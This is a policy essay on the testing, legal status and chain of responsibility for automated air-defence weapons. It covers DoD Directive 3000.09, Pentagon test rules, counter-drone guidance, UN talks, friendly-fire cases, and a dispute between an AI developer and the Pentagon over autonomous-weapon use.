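DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024, requires withheld test data and a plan for monitoring changes in the system or its surroundings that may require more testing. Testers must support ways of detecting changes in the incoming data, disengaging the system and returning to an earlier version or a safer mode. They must also assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual sets no general error rate or number of trials, so each programme has to justify its own.

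Official reviews suggest that testers have trouble meeting such requirements. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported that DOT&E found testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to test technologies such as AI. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found that Pentagon test policies did not fully follow leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. It made 13 recommendations.

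In March 2026 DOT&E said it would overhaul test policy and manuals to help the Pentagon field weapons faster. Counter-drone weapons, where much of the new learned targeting is appearing, are under similar pressure. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo that aims to reform the lengthy approval process for buying and fielding them. Some of the delay may well be unnecessary paperwork. But if a faster process leaves time for only 300 trials, all without errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%.

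### An enemy who adapts

Critics can object that no feasible test covers an enemy who watches how a system behaves and then changes tactics. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites theoretical results that support this objection. They show that no guarantee can hold under arbitrary changes unless it rests on assumptions about the change or the system is allowed to decline to act in some cases.

The usual way to limit a learned system's errors is to use it only in conditions in which it has passed its tests. The Department of Defense guidebook similarly recommends certifying a system for specific tasks and adding others as evidence accumulates. This is sensible, but crews at war tend to use weapons for purposes beyond those intended. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving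 vehicles. An enemy who discovers which conditions make the weapon hold fire can also choose to attack in those conditions.

A large trial can be a much better guide to the risk of engaging friendly aircraft than to the risk of missing attackers. An enemy can redesign his drones in ways nobody can predict, but friendly pilots and airlines are not trying to fool the defence, and their flights are available for testing every day. The enemy can still increase the risk to friendly aircraft by damaging them, jamming their transponders or forcing them off their planned routes, so testers need to include friendly flights in those conditions.

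## Who may choose the settings, and who answers for them?

Other people have made most of the decisions about a track before the crew sees it. Engineers have written or trained the firing criteria, officials have approved the weapon, and commanders have issued the rules of engagement. But after a mistake, investigators usually start with the crew and its captain.

### From the Pentagon to the console

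American forces divide the choices among roughly six levels, though the details vary between services:

| Level | What it decides | Can it stop a shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon leaders | Which weapons may enter development and service | No |
| The services and their manufacturers | Built-in criteria, displays, testing and training | No, but they can correct or withdraw a faulty system |
| Commander of the operation | Rules of engagement | Rarely in time |
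| Air defence commander | Weapons control status, safe corridors, who may approve engagements | Sometimes, if somebody asks before launch |
| Ship's captain or battalion | Modes, sectors, when the weapon is on | Yes |
| Operators | Individual shots, within their orders | Yes, if they have time |

One ship can act at two of these levels. Gettysburg, which fired at friendly jets in 2024, also ran air defence for its carrier group, so it would normally have been the ship to question another ship's shot. The right of self-defence also lets a crew fire without approval from the levels above it, as the Patriot crew did when it shot down the Tornado in 2003.

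Commanders remain answerable for what they delegate. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which lists responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander has. A lieutenant can understand "protect the airfield but spare our returning fighters", but an automatic weapon can follow that order only if somebody turns it into criteria for speed, height and sector. That person may be several levels away from the commander who gave the order.

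### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can override still counts, so the veto and automatic settings are both autonomous. The consent setting is semi-autonomous, because the operator selects each target or a specific group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft. Aegis is autonomous when it follows a rule to fire at anything low, fast and inbound, even though a person wrote the rule, because the rule specifies only a general class of targets.

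The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It bans no weapon, as the legal website Lawfare pointed out, and it does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that a human had to authorise the engagement at some point, and it calls him "simply wrong". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides.

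Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, but many defensive weapons are exempt. The exemption covers an operator-supervised weapon that fires at equipment rather than people and defends a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden or saturating attacks. That describes Phalanx closely, and Patriot in automatic mode fairly well. Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary approval process. Commanders need senior approval to use them for any other purpose, so a gun allowed to fire automatically at people would need the review.

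The exemption makes sense when the target is a fast missile, but "operator-supervised" describes the weapon's design. The definition requires that operators be able to stop an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it sets no minimum time for doing so. A weapon with an override could therefore qualify even if its operator had only a few seconds to use it. The target may also be a crewed aircraft, which presumably counts as equipment under the exemption even though there are people inside.

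The policy accepts the trade-off between the two kinds of error. It asks developers to reduce mistaken engagements "to acceptable levels" while accomplishing the mission, and explains that this does not mean never firing. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so the people who approve each weapon have to choose one.

There is little public evidence of how well the senior review works. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, published before the 2023 revision, reported that no part of the department had yet triggered the complete process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not say whether it had reviewed any weapon.

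### The revision and the pressure for speed

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September, and a review every year afterwards. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this schedule is the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

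A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, warning that weaker safeguards risked friendly fire and civilian harm. Gallego (2026) added that such an incident could lead allies to restrict American use of their bases and airspace, and that an adversary might provoke one to bring about those restrictions. If he is right, F should be larger than the number of people aboard whenever a battery is on an ally's territory.

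Other policies have moved towards speed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, for a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. This is a move from requiring human consent towards allowing a human veto. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Phalanx has for decades had a mode with no human in the loop, so the statement can't describe every weapon the department owns.

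The counter-drone memo is more specific. Hegseth signed it on 28 September, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, and Vincent reported a corrected copy in November. It reasonably tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. But an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Neither ExecutiveGov nor the department's press release mentions a duty to explain an approval, so an official who is unsure will find it easier to approve the request.

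The memo also stops a service from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The effect depends on what counts as material, because an unaltered drone gun that was safe on an empty range may be much less safe beside an airport. The press release, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the rules for operational use have not changed. The memo therefore mainly affects who gets a weapon and how soon, rather than when a crew may fire it.

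### Britain's narrower definition

Britain has described similar weapons very differently. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) reports that British doctrine in 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Britain also declared in that doctrine that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In doctrine from 2022, it softened the definition but made a similar promise about armed aircraft.

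Britain's 2017 definition counts a weapon as autonomous only if it can understand intent. Phalanx cannot, so under that definition a navy could run it in automatic mode without possessing an autonomous weapon. The American definition includes Phalanx. Lundgren and Wood call the British wording unhelpfully narrow and think it was meant to serve a political aim. A government's promise not to build autonomous weapons may therefore do little to restrict its air defences, depending on the definition it uses.

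### An airliner and a friendly fighter in law

The same false label can lead to the downing of an airliner or a friendly fighter, but the two cases raise different legal questions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the main duties under the law of armed conflict as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate civilian harm and taking feasible precautions. These duties also apply to defensive fire. They protect an airliner's passengers, but not the crew of a friendly fighter, who are combatants on the same side as those firing.

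What is feasible depends partly on time. An operator with six seconds can do very little to check a track, but the commander who chose the settings may have had days. If a weapon on automatic hits an airliner on a published air route, the hardest legal question may be why nobody blocked that sector. A reasonable mistake about a target does not necessarily break the law, and a state may pay compensation without admitting a violation, as the United States later did for the victims of Iran Air flight 655.

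Friendly fire is mainly a matter for military discipline, safety rules and relations between allies, so a weapon could pass its legal review and still seriously endanger friendly pilots flying past it. Armed forces have strong reasons of their own to protect those pilots, whereas foreign airline passengers depend much more on the law. The directive covers both cases with the term "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

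### The UN talks

For more than a decade, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. In 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible set of rules but not on whether they should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status.

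According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed to an October resolution of a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

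It is unclear how much any of this would change air defence. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A gun that fires only at missiles would probably be restricted. A weapon that uses a learned classifier might come closer to being banned if its makers could not show how the classifier behaves on unfamiliar tracks.

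The experts' definition covers systems that can select and engage a target, without human intervention, in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object that this also covers weapons meant for use only against equipment, because debris from an intercepted target can fall on a town. This breadth is useful for air defence, because a definition limited to weapons designed to kill people could leave out a missile battery that shoots down an airliner.

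### Has air defence made weak control acceptable?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that decades of practice with air defence systems established what states regard as an appropriate human role, without open debate. On their account, armed forces gave these systems more and more of the work of finding and choosing targets, and left operators to supervise a process they often couldn't follow. Each step had a practical justification, usually speed. A person at the console came to count as human control, even if that person could do little.

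They say operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the computer's choice, not just press a button to approve it. By that standard, the Patriot crews of 2003 had little real control, even though people sat at every console.

Defenders reply that these systems are narrow, supervised and life-saving, and that a rule requiring unhurried judgement about a sea-skimming missile would leave the people on the ship to die. This reply is convincing for the last seconds of a missile attack, as long as the weapon's criteria exclude most friendly aircraft. It is weaker for aircraft that a crew could watch for several minutes.

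The reply also deals with whether the weapons are justified, while Bode and Watts mostly worry about what people later use them to justify. Some evidence supports that worry. In 2023, when the Pentagon planned to field thousands of cheap drones, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that these were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. But DefenseScoop reports that she also pointed to Aegis and Phalanx as proof that the military had used autonomy for decades and kept getting better at it. A good record against missiles at sea is poor evidence about a drone searching for targets over land. It is harder to show that air defence caused the wider acceptance, since armies facing fast attacks might have reached the same position without it.

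### Who took the blame

| Case | Whom officials held responsible | Known penalty | Earlier decisions that contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Crew members had made errors, but nobody was found deserving of punishment | None | Guidance to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy |
| Tornado, 2003 | Nobody; the crew had followed its rules | None known | Very broad missile criteria and weak rules of engagement |
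| F/A-18, 2003 | The tactical director, according to the Army's board | None; CENTCOM did not discipline anyone | Known classification faults and poor training |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain, with failures at several levels | Not public | IFF faults across the fleet and a shortened exercise |

Investigators looked beyond the crews. In a statement to the British Parliament on the Tornado (Hansard, 2004), a minister repeated the inquiry's criticism of Patriot's criteria and rules of engagement but did not name anyone who had chosen them. After Vincennes, General Crist ordered a correction to the guidance on labelling tracks. In these cases the armed forces were more willing to correct an earlier decision than to hold a particular person responsible for it.

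The Gettysburg case is the hardest to judge because the Navy removed the names and any punishments from its report. A senior officer told reporters that "accountability actions were taken across all the operators involved", according to TWZ. The ship got a new captain just over a month after the shootdown, but nobody has said publicly that this was a punishment. "Operators" would not normally include the people who accepted faulty Aegis software, and there is no public sign that the Navy held any of them responsible.

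Accepting a known fault can be justified, because withdrawing a battery until its software is perfect could lead to more deaths. Failing to tell the crew about the fault, as happened with the Patriot units in Kuwait and the watch on Gettysburg, is much harder to excuse. The people who knew about those faults had far longer to pass on a warning than the crews had to decide.

A record of who accepted each known fault, why, and which crews received a warning about it would be a better start than punishing crews more severely. An operator who expects a court martial for hitting friendly forces, but only sympathy for letting an attacker through, will hold fire too often. The counter-drone memo already requires a named owner and a deadline for every obstacle to approval, and the Pentagon could require the same for every firing criterion.

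### When the criteria come from a company's model

Such a record matters more for learned systems, because no one writes their criteria down. If a classifier was not trained on airliners at normal cruising speed, responsibility may lie with whoever built the training set, whoever tested the classifier or whoever sent it somewhere new. The directive and the Pentagon's test manual both require monitoring for such changes. Yet KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey in which three of 10 officials working on military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Not all of the projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage.

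A company can also try to set limits. In 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, among other purposes, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported that an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting. By late October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute raises the question of whether a maker may rule out a setting that a commander wants, although it was not about an air defence weapon.

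The June 2026 order favours the commander. According to Small Wars Journal's summary (2026), it requires contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. This is sensible for a missile battery, since a crew under attack can't depend on a company's permission to fire. But the maker of a learned classifier may be the first to discover that an update has made the classifier mistake airliners for missiles. If the company can't switch the system off, it needs a fast way to reach an official with the power to do so.
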